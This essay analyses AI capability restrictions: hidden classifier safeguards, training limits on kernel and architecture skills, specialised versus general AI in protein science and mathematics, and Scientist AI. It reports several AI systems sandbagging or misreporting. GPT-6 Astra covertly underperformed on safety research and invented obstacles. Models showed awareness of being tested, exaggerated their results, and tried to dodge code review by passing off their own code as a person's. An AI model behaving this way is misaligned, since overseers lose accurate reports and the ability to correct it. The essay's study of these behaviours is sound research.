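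Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This launch figure covers the subjects Anthropic was then handing to Opus 4.8, so it isn't the share for AI development.

Most of a fairly accurate classifier's flags can be wrong when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 concerns frontier development, and the classifier flags 95% of those sessions and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 sessions, it flags 95 real cases and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

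When the handover is visible, someone the classifier flags by mistake can rephrase the request or use another company's model. Under the hidden version, a researcher might have blamed the idea when an experiment kept failing. Secrecy makes a safeguard harder to get around, because people can't easily test different wordings if they can't tell when the filter is triggered. But it also harms everyone the filter flags wrongly.

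The hidden version of the safeguard also resembled a risk that Anthropic considers in its system card, that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. In the first edition, that discussion had a footnote about the alignment of models with the hidden safeguard. Anthropic deleted the footnote when it changed the safeguard. If a company sometimes secretly makes its model less helpful, outsiders will find it harder to tell deliberate policy from sabotage by the model.

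### Safety or a commercial lead

Anthropic said it worried that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a written rule does little to stop people who are willing to break it, so Anthropic wanted classifiers to enforce the ban.

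Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its commercial lead. The system card gives this charge some support, since its table of contents refers to "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's own researchers could also keep using the model for the work that the company denied to rivals.

The two motives would lead to much the same policy. Slowing a careless rival reduces the danger and also protects sales. Even the exemption for most AI research fits both motives, because academics and small companies are customers more than competitors. The safeguard apparently slowed careful rivals as much as careless ones, as a purely commercial one would, but a classifier that reads conversations could hardly tell them apart. A restriction that also hindered Anthropic's own research would be better evidence that the company cared about the pace of AI development.

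Whatever the motive, the June safeguard limited only permissions, because the classifiers were separate from the model and left its abilities intact.

### What the weaker model takes away

A rival whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets help, so the safeguard can only remove the difference between the two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large that difference is. In this pilot experiment, METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is probably smaller.

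Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares the models when they work alone. Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a contest to improve a small language model's optimizer, the part of the training code that determines how to adjust the weights. The company measured how much of the gap to the human record each model closed. The 24-hour figures below are calculated from its published scores.

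| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed in best result | Agent time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 35.9% | 6.1 |

The best results aren't a fair comparison because some models worked much longer than others. But Fable 5 was already well ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours, so the handover takes away a useful amount of help, at least until another company offers a model as good.

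Fable 5's result suggests a gap in the safeguard. Training a small model isn't frontier development, so the classifiers presumably let this work through. But developers often try an idea on small models before paying for a large run, and a better optimizer might help at both sizes. A classifier broad enough to block this work would also block much of the academic research Anthropic wanted to leave alone.

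### Two skills held back in training

The November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models solved two open problems in black hole physics during pre-release testing. They also designed three working electronic devices from scratch and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

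During training, Anthropic reportedly held two of the new model's skills to about the level of Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from September. One skill is optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on an AI chip. The other is improving model architecture, the arrangement of a neural network's parts.

Both skills let a developer do more with the same number of chips. Suppose better kernels let each chip do 20% more arithmetic, and a better architecture reaches the same performance with 20% less arithmetic. Together they have the same effect as 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times as many chips. Neither skill seems very important to physics or medicine, so both are sensible candidates for removal if a developer can remove them without damaging anything else.

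However, a limit set at Opus 5.5's level is still high. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) compares Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes are good enough to merge into a real software project. Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting scored almost the same as Fable 5.2 at a high setting, but cost $12.82 per task, compared with $6.72 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most programming.

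A ceiling at this level makes sense if the aim is to add no new danger. The company already sells Opus 5.5, so a model no better at kernel engineering gives people no ability in that area that they can't already buy. A minimal AI would need a stricter standard, set by what the pivotal act requires. A ceiling defined by the company's latest product would also rise every time that product improved.

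The limits don't seem to have hurt the model's general programming ability. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although the models ran at different effort settings. A better test of the limits' effect would compare Fable 5.2 with the same model trained without them.

It is also better at biology than Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts worked on research plans with the model, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card. Graders estimated that the experts' results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If two skills really stayed level while biology improved this much, that is some evidence that developers can hold back some skills without holding back others.

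### Leaving out practice, or teaching failure

How far anyone should trust a limit of this kind depends greatly on how the developer sets it. The simplest way is to leave out practice. Developers improve a model's programming by giving it huge numbers of tasks and rewarding good solutions. Kernels suit this method well because a computer can check that a kernel is correct and time how long it takes to run. Without kernel tasks, the model would have only what it picked up from text and from other programming.

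Anthropic had done something similar with an earlier model, Opus 5. The commentary *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic deliberately avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests, but it couldn't combine large numbers of exploits as Mythos 5 could. This is encouraging, though the commentary attributes only part of the difference to the missing training. Opus 5 also cost half as much and lacked some of what the commentary calls "big model smell", so it might have been worse at attacks even with that training.

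The other way is to train the model to do badly, for example by rewarding it for writing slow kernels. This could lower a score quickly, but the model might learn to recognise kernel tasks and hold back on them while keeping the skill. A little further training could then undo the effect, as it can with unlearning.

The two methods could produce identical scores at release. As with unlearning, researchers could tell them apart by training the model on a small number of kernel tasks and measuring how fast it improved.

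Leaving practice out of training has its own weakness, because the model can practise after its release. With a chip, a timer and a week, it can write a kernel, time it and try again. Its makers have avoided training it to be an expert, but it can still learn from results. For a pivotal act that lasts months, they would also have to restrict what it can practise on.

### METR's training contest

METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a "substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

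This seems at first to contradict the reported limits. Faster kernels and better architectures are two obvious ways to speed up training, so a model that Anthropic had held back in both should have struggled.

But an entrant can also win by improving the optimizer, choosing better training data or changing how fast the model learns at each stage. Suppose each of these three approaches, as well as better kernels and a better architecture, could make training 10% faster. An entrant that used all five would train 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times as fast, while one that could make no progress on kernels or architecture would train 1.1³ = 1.33 times as fast. The second entrant could still be a large improvement on an older model that had found only one or two of the five.

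Also, METR compared Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.1, whereas the reported ceiling was Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 was much better than Fable 5.1 at the contest, Mythos 5.2 could improve on Fable 5.1 without exceeding the ceiling. METR (2026) had given Opus 5.5 the same contest in September, so the most useful comparison would be between the Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 results, with the gains from kernels and architecture counted separately.

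METR made its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, using a version it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Later training could have changed either skill.

Even with the limits, the model was better at AI research overall than its predecessor, at least in that early version. This doesn't show that the limits failed. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

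### Do the skills separate?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides some of the best evidence that AI research is a separate ability. Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

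Fable 5 was among the best models in the world at programming and science when it failed this test. Its failure is evidence that a model can be clever enough to do science without being able to do frontier AI research.

There are also reasons to expect some separation. Much of what frontier developers know, such as which results from small models hold up in large ones, is unpublished and can't be worked out just by thinking. Testing a new idea about training properly can take weeks and a lot of money, so a model has few examples to learn from.

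But Fable 5's weakness at inventing training methods was accidental, so it could disappear in the next model without anyone deciding to remove it. A developer needs a weakness that lasts while the rest of the system improves.

The test may also have measured general inventiveness. To show that the models are weak at AI research in particular, Epoch AI would need to give them an equally new problem in another field, such as chemistry, with similar feedback and a similar budget. If they again reached 2% and 15% of the human result, their weakness would have little to do with AI research.

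Several observations suggest a general weakness of this kind. Both models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their results. When METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes on Mythos 5.2's biology describe "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", including a habit of overestimating the novelty of small variations. These are failures to judge what matters, so a developer who fixes them to improve a model's biology will probably improve its AI research too.

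The overlap in ordinary technique is even larger. To solve a problem about black holes, a model may have to set up equations, find an approximation, write code to check it and notice when a number looks wrong. Designing a new architecture involves much the same work with different equations. Even kernels aren't specific to AI, because physicists also need large simulations to run fast on the same kinds of chip.

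AI research also takes more than one ability. Fable 5 closed far more of the gap than GPT-5.6 Sol in Prime Intellect's contest, but Sol did better in Epoch AI's test. The contest rewards steady improvement of a well-known public program, and the models may have read about earlier winning entries. Epoch AI's test required a method that the models hadn't seen. To keep a model from improving AI, a developer would have to limit both kinds of work, and a low score on one is only weak evidence that the model would do badly on the other.

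The evidence fits a modest version of the claim that skills can be separated. Developers can probably keep a model from becoming an expert in a narrow specialty if that expertise takes a lot of dedicated practice. They are much less likely to succeed in building an excellent scientist that stays poor at AI research as a whole, because the missing specialties rely on abilities the model needs for science. Yudkowsky's analogy of red and blue cars seems roughly right, except that a driver who has never driven a blue car may be noticeably slower in one for a while.

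### When a model holds back

A model can also score low on work it could have done. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a case OpenAI found. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research.

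The tasks were matched, so a lack of skill can't easily explain the difference. Anyone who saw only the first score would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. Astra instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

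A similar comparison could test the limits on Mythos 5.2. Researchers could ask for the same kernel twice, once for training a language model and once for simulating black holes. If the second kernel were much faster, the model would have the skill and be withholding it. Equal speeds would suggest that it isn't withholding the skill, though a clever model might recognise the calculation under either description and hold back both times.

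The model might also recognise that it is being tested. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that the new models voice suspicion of being tested more often than any of its other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure based on the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

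cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits were about conduct, so they don't show that Mythos 5.2 hides its skills. They do make it harder to treat any single low score as a measure of what the model can do.

A model that only withholds a skill still has the capability. A change in its goals, or a prompt that makes the work sound acceptable, could lead it to use the full skill at once. A model that never acquired the skill would at least need time to learn it, and its operators might notice.

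OpenAI's finding also points to a risk in limiting a model by rewarding failure. The gap in Astra's work grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown essentially no gap. If a model can start to underperform quietly without anyone intending it, a developer who deliberately trains a model to underperform on kernels can't be sure it will do so only there. The habit could spread to alignment research, which uses many of the same tools and which the developer presumably wants done well.

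Leaving out practice avoids teaching that habit, but it could also make the model worse at safety work. The choice of which skills to hold back reduces this risk. Researchers who study what goes on inside a network seldom need the fastest possible kernel, so holding back that skill should hinder them little. Holding back skill in architecture design could hinder safety work more, because some proposals for safer AI involve changing the architecture, as the removable modules of Roland and colleagues do.

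### The developer's own models

A limit on a public model doesn't have to apply inside the company that sells it. In June, the restriction was a filter, and Anthropic's staff could use the model without it. Anthropic describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release. A limit set in training is harder to avoid, because staff who use the released weights have the same limited model as everyone else. But the company could train another version that includes the missing practice, or keep an earlier one.

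The effect of the limits depends heavily on whether Anthropic uses the limited model for its own research. If it does, it gives up some speed, and the limits slow the development of stronger AI at one of the leading companies. If it keeps an unlimited version for itself, the limits mainly slow its customers and rivals, and the critics' complaint about the June safeguards applies again.

Anthropic has judged that its models are not close to replacing its researchers. In June, it based this partly on the models' mistakes, which included reporting a software release as healthy without checking properly and trying to pass off the model's code as a person's to avoid a second review. It also found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, released in September, again placed the model well below the company's human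 researchers and engineers.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have judged differently by November, because METR had by then estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of a large team of top researchers, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a factor of 1.9 is dramatic. Either way, holding back a public model in two skills would have done little to prevent an acceleration that came from models and tools inside the company.

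Outsiders can check this only with the developer's help. METR tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, with access that Anthropic provided, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models. To confirm that a company was keeping to such a limit, an inspector would need to know which models its researchers use, what tasks those models were trained on, and whether any of them perform worse when a task looks like a test.

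## Specialised and general AI in protein science and mathematics

Anthropic started with a general model and held back two of its skills. A developer could instead build a system with only one skill, which would leave much less to hold back. Protein science and mathematics are good tests of how far such systems can get. Specialised AI produced the first hard results in both fields. General models have since gone well beyond it in mathematics, while in protein science, which kind of AI does better depends on the task.

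### How AlphaFold folds a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. In 2020, the second version won CASP, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures, by a very wide margin.

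AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The program keeps one set of numbers for the sequences and another for the pairs of positions, and it uses each set to refine the other dozens of times. A last stage turns the result into coordinates for the atoms.

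In *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of one such program as it processed a protein that folds into a hairpin, then copied that activity into the program's run on a protein that forms a helix. Copying the sequence numbers could turn the helix into a hairpin in the early layers, and copying the pair numbers could do so in the later layers. Such programs therefore seem to move information about the amino acids into the pair numbers first and work out the geometry afterwards.

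AlphaFold 2 learned from protein sequences and measured structures, and it returns only a predicted shape with an estimate of how reliable each part is. Neither its training nor its output concerns people, computers or plans. It is about as close as anyone has come to a minimal AI for a hard scientific problem. Somebody could misuse its predictions, but it is difficult to see how getting better at predicting structures would make the program a danger to its operators.

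### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 covers much more of biology. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released it with several partners in 2025. It predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) lists Evo 2's training data as 8.8 trillion letters from all domains of life.

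Its makers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, livestock and crops, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. This is similar to filtering a language model's text, but it is easier to decide what to remove. A genome in a database usually comes with the name of its species, whereas a web page isn't labelled as useful for making a weapon.

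*ViroBench* (2026) tested how well Evo 2 can write viral genes. On short genes, the largest version, with 40 billion weights, matched 27.3% of the letters, and the smallest, with one billion, matched 26.9%. The extra size hardly helped, and both scores were close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four letters. But matching a gene letter by letter is a very demanding test, so a model could score near chance and still have learned something about viruses.

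*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well Evo 2 modelled the excluded sequences, predicted the effects of mutations and predicted how virulent a virus is, before and after further training on the missing kind of virus. It also used probes, which are simple models that predict an answer from another model's internal activity. Further training quickly restored some of the missing knowledge, and the probes found some relevant information even without that training.

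The probe result is the more worrying one for a minimal AI, because nobody would retrain such an AI on viruses. Viruses depend on their hosts' genetic code and cell machinery. Evo 2's training covered both extensively, so it may have learned something about viruses indirectly. The gap also doesn't make the model weak elsewhere. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked in the laboratory.

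### General models and proteins

In 2025, OpenAI still used a specialised model for protein science. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, which was trained on proteins together with information about their evolution and function. In 2026, OpenAI turned to its general models. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, reports that these models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code.

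The main laboratory test was to design binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding to something in the body. For one target, the model proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would support the fit. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for each of five targets.

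The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program from 2023, reported a 19% success rate. At that rate, 322 designs would have produced about 61 binders. This comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different targets and different criteria for binding.

GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models, which supplied the amino acid sequences for the three-dimensional shapes it designed and chose which candidates to test. A good filter discards many failures before anyone makes them, so GPT-6.2 might have done worse alone. It did much better at an easier task, redesigning parts of antibodies that already bind. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 bound, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies still bound the target.

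Claude acquired a similar skill in a different way. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with each protein's letters shuffled. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a larger difference than any open protein language model achieved. GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 showed almost no difference. The recent Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as expected if they had learned from the sequences themselves.

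Fable 5.2 probably learned to continue obscure proteins from specialist data, which it seems to have been trained on in addition to general data. Other leading models without that data lack the skill. A developer who wants to leave the skill out might therefore only need to exclude protein sequences from the training data. But GPT-6.2, which shows no sign of such training and couldn't continue an obscure protein, still reasoned its way to new proteins that bind.

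Specialised programs remain well ahead of general models at predicting unfamiliar structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 general models working as coding agents, which had to predict structures without using any other neural network. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted positions match the real ones. Fable 5.2 did best, scoring 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 when it couldn't. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that resembled a known structure, but averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score on proteins for which a search found no such structure.

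| Task | Specialised system | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a structure similar to a known one | AlphaFold 3, slightly ahead | Coding agents |
| Predicting a structure unlike any known one | AlphaFold 3, far ahead | Less than half its score |
| Designing binders (share that bound in the laboratory) | RFdiffusion, 19% | GPT-6.2 with specialised help, 10.9% |
| Designing a protein around a given feature (share that passed computer checks) | RFdiffusion, 27.8% | An internal OpenAI model, 43.7% |
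| Predicting the next amino acid (real minus shuffled accuracy) | ProGen3-3B, 32.5 points | Fable 5.2, 45.1 points |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people had greatly underestimated coding agents. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, is more sceptical that general models have overtaken AlphaFold, and attributes their success to memory. Performance drops sharply without databases, which fits this explanation, although a human expert would also do badly without them.

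A general model can also learn to predict protein structures. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained an ordinary chat model to do this from its own internal states. It did about as well as SimpleFold, a dedicated folding model with a simpler design than AlphaFold's. Unlike AlphaFold, it could also use the predicted structure to explain in plain language what a protein does. A company that already has a chat model may therefore prefer to add structure prediction to it rather than maintain a separate program.

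Specialised systems are improving too. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, a folding program whose predictions in May greatly increased the number of known protein structures.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics went from specialised to general systems faster. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

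AlphaProof worked entirely in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It learned by attempting a huge number of problems and reinforcing the proofs that passed. People first had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean. Some solutions took three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Even these systems weren't purely specialised. Too few practice problems were available in Lean, so DeepMind used its general model Gemini to translate about a million into the language.

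A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and reached gold-medal level. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit.

AI systems next took on research mathematics. In February 2026, mathematicians set them a test called First Proof, made up of problems they couldn't have seen before, and Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI put its own score at six out of ten. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that an OpenAI language model settled Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, in May. Williams also reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

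On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

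A general model therefore found what no specialised prover had, but a very narrow program made the result trustworthy. The checker only tests whether each line follows from earlier ones, so nobody had to trust or even understand Claude's reasoning. This division of work is close to ideal for safety, but it requires a problem whose answer a program can check.

Yudkowsky nevertheless took the proof as a warning. Williams quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the news to a private company making a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams also considers the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. In 2021, Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as people do.

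This theorem may not have been beyond human reach. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. If the draft is correct, Claude reached a result that a person was also about to reach. That would still be impressive, but it would be weaker evidence that Claude has an ability people lack.

### Which kind of problem a pivotal act is

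Specialised systems came before general ones where people had many solved examples and an easy way to score a new answer. AlphaFold had protein structures measured over decades, and AlphaProof had a million practice problems and Lean to check its proofs. General models did well on the great open problems of 2026 even though each problem was the only one of its kind and so had no solved examples. But a proof can still be scored easily and reliably, and a failed attempt does no harm.

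A pivotal act has neither advantage, because nobody has a collection of past pivotal acts to train on and the only complete test is to carry one out. It would therefore be harder for a specialised system than protein folding, and the mathematical results only partly indicate how well a general model would do at a pivotal act.

Some parts of a pivotal act could be more like the problems that specialised AI can solve. In Yudkowsky's example of microscopic machines that disable AI chips, predicting the shape of one component is much like AlphaFold's problem, and making two components stick together is much like designing a protein binder. A specialised system could do both jobs with almost no dangerous knowledge. But there is no database for training a system to decide which components the machine needs, or what to do when it fails outdoors, so the developers would still need a person or another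 system for that work.

Mohnen and colleagues studied which protein structures experimenters published after AlphaFold 2, a very good narrow tool. The number of proteins solved for the first time didn't rise, and most of the newly solved ones were close to proteins that scientists had already solved. Structures showing new arrangements or interactions became more common, while those from new protein families became rarer. These findings describe people's choices rather than a limit of the program, but they suggest that a narrow tool may draw its users towards the problems it already handles well, and a pivotal act would almost certainly involve a different kind of problem.

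### People with several narrow tools

People might be able to supply the generality and leave the AI narrow. Protein designers already work this way. They use one program to propose shapes, another to choose sequences and a third to predict whether the result will fold and bind. The designers themselves decide what to try next.

In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude do the protein designer's work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude chose where on each target to aim, ran publicly available specialised programs and picked the final designs, with almost no human involvement after the first prompt. It found binders for 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of its designs bound, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

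The tools contributed a lot to the result. Claude's prompt, about 30,000 tokens long, explained how to run a design campaign, including which programs to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude hadn't suddenly learned protein physics. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, credits the high hit rate mainly to ESMFold2, which the prompt told Claude to use for scoring designs and which few people in the field had adopted yet.

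This is encouraging for the minimality principle. If experts can write most of the necessary judgement into a prompt, the coordinator doesn't need to be very clever, and perhaps a person could do the job with the same instructions. But the experts could write that prompt only because they had run many such campaigns. Nobody has carried out a pivotal act, so nobody could write 30,000 tokens of practical advice on one.

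People are also slower, though this may delay a project less than the difference in speed suggests. Suppose an expert needs three weeks to design a set of molecules, Claude needs two days, and the laboratory needs four weeks to test them either way. Claude designs about ten times as fast, but a full round still takes 4.3 weeks, compared with 7 for the expert. Ten rounds take 43 weeks instead of 70. When experiments take up most of the time, a project can keep people in charge with a moderate delay, though whether it can accept even that depends on how close its rivals are. In pure mathematics, where a computer can check an attempt almost at once, human coordinators would slow a project far more.

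AlphaFold 2 has been publicly available since 2021, and thousands of capable people have used it alongside other narrow tools. None has performed anything like a pivotal act, but most weren't trying to, so this is only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts.

### Whether narrow AI can deliver most of the benefits

Some people think the world doesn't need AGI because safe narrow systems could provide almost everything people hope to get from it, such as treatments for ageing or ways to limit climate change. They note that people who say only AGI can do these things often don't know how much narrow AI already contributes to research. One comparison is with stem cells, which can become almost any kind of tissue but are especially prone to turn cancerous. The body therefore keeps few of them and does nearly all its work with specialised cells.

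The comparison works less well for coordination, because liver cells belong to an animal whose brain does the planning. Eric Drexler offers an answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that many separate AI services, each with a bounded task and directed by people, could together do whatever a single general agent could, so no one system would need to be general.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes the best-known case against relying on tools. An AI that chooses its own experiments, gathers its own data and acts on the results will learn faster than one that waits for a person at each step, so people who want results will keep turning tools into agents. Anthropic's protein campaign is a small example. The specialised programs were already available, and the company got more out of them by removing the human operator.

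The protein results still support the narrow view for much of medicine. AlphaFold and its successors have been very useful without modelling people, and general models often get their best results by running them. But cures wouldn't end the acute risk period. Like Aguirre's Tool AI, narrow systems would be enough only if governments kept everyone from building AGI.

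## Scientist AI: leaving out goals and plans

AlphaFold is safe partly because it knows little. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI that knows a great deal but is safe because it has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the proposed system Scientist AI.

The Scientist AI proposal treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on an AI's intelligence, its goal-directedness and its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, but very little goal-directedness and very few affordances. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, which predict that an apple will fall but have no preference about where it lands.

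### Theories and probabilities

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to work out how likely an answer is. It doesn't pick the best theory and ignore the rest, but weights each one by how well the data support it:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a batch of batteries keeps failing. The data make it 70% likely that damp is the cause and 30% likely that an impurity is. Drying the cells would work 90% of the time if the problem is damp and 10% if it is an impurity. The machine would calculate the chance that drying works as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. For a real question, nobody could sum over every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum.

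People can use the same numbers to choose experiments. The two theories predict different results from drying, so trying it would be informative. Bengio and colleagues hope to speed up science this way, without building an agent to do it.

### How it answers a question

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design, which starts with the training data. A language model learns to continue human text, so it can also learn to imitate the goals and deceptions in it. For Scientist AI, developers would separate facts from records of what people said. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a certain person wrote certain words on a certain date. If somebody wrote that a drug works, the model has to consider several possible explanations for the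 claim, including that the drug does work and that the manufacturer paid the author.

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. The Predictor can answer immediately, or another component, the Explainer, can first generate intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. In the second case, the Predictor evaluates the steps and averages over several explanations.

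Ordinary software decides whether to release the Predictor's answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this estimate, the software has the Predictor calculate the probability of serious harm with and without its release. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would cause harm, so the software withholds it.

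The formal rule compares the odds of harm in the two cases:

Δ = ln (odds of harm after release / odds of harm after silence)

The software withholds any answer for which Δ reaches a chosen threshold. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer (an invented figure) and 30% with it, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so Δ would be about 3.7.

### Training without a stake in the result

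LawZero illustrates the danger of a predictor that can influence what it predicts by imagining a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict Brazil's result. One way to be right is to predict a defeat and then play badly. An AI could learn a similar strategy if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after their release.

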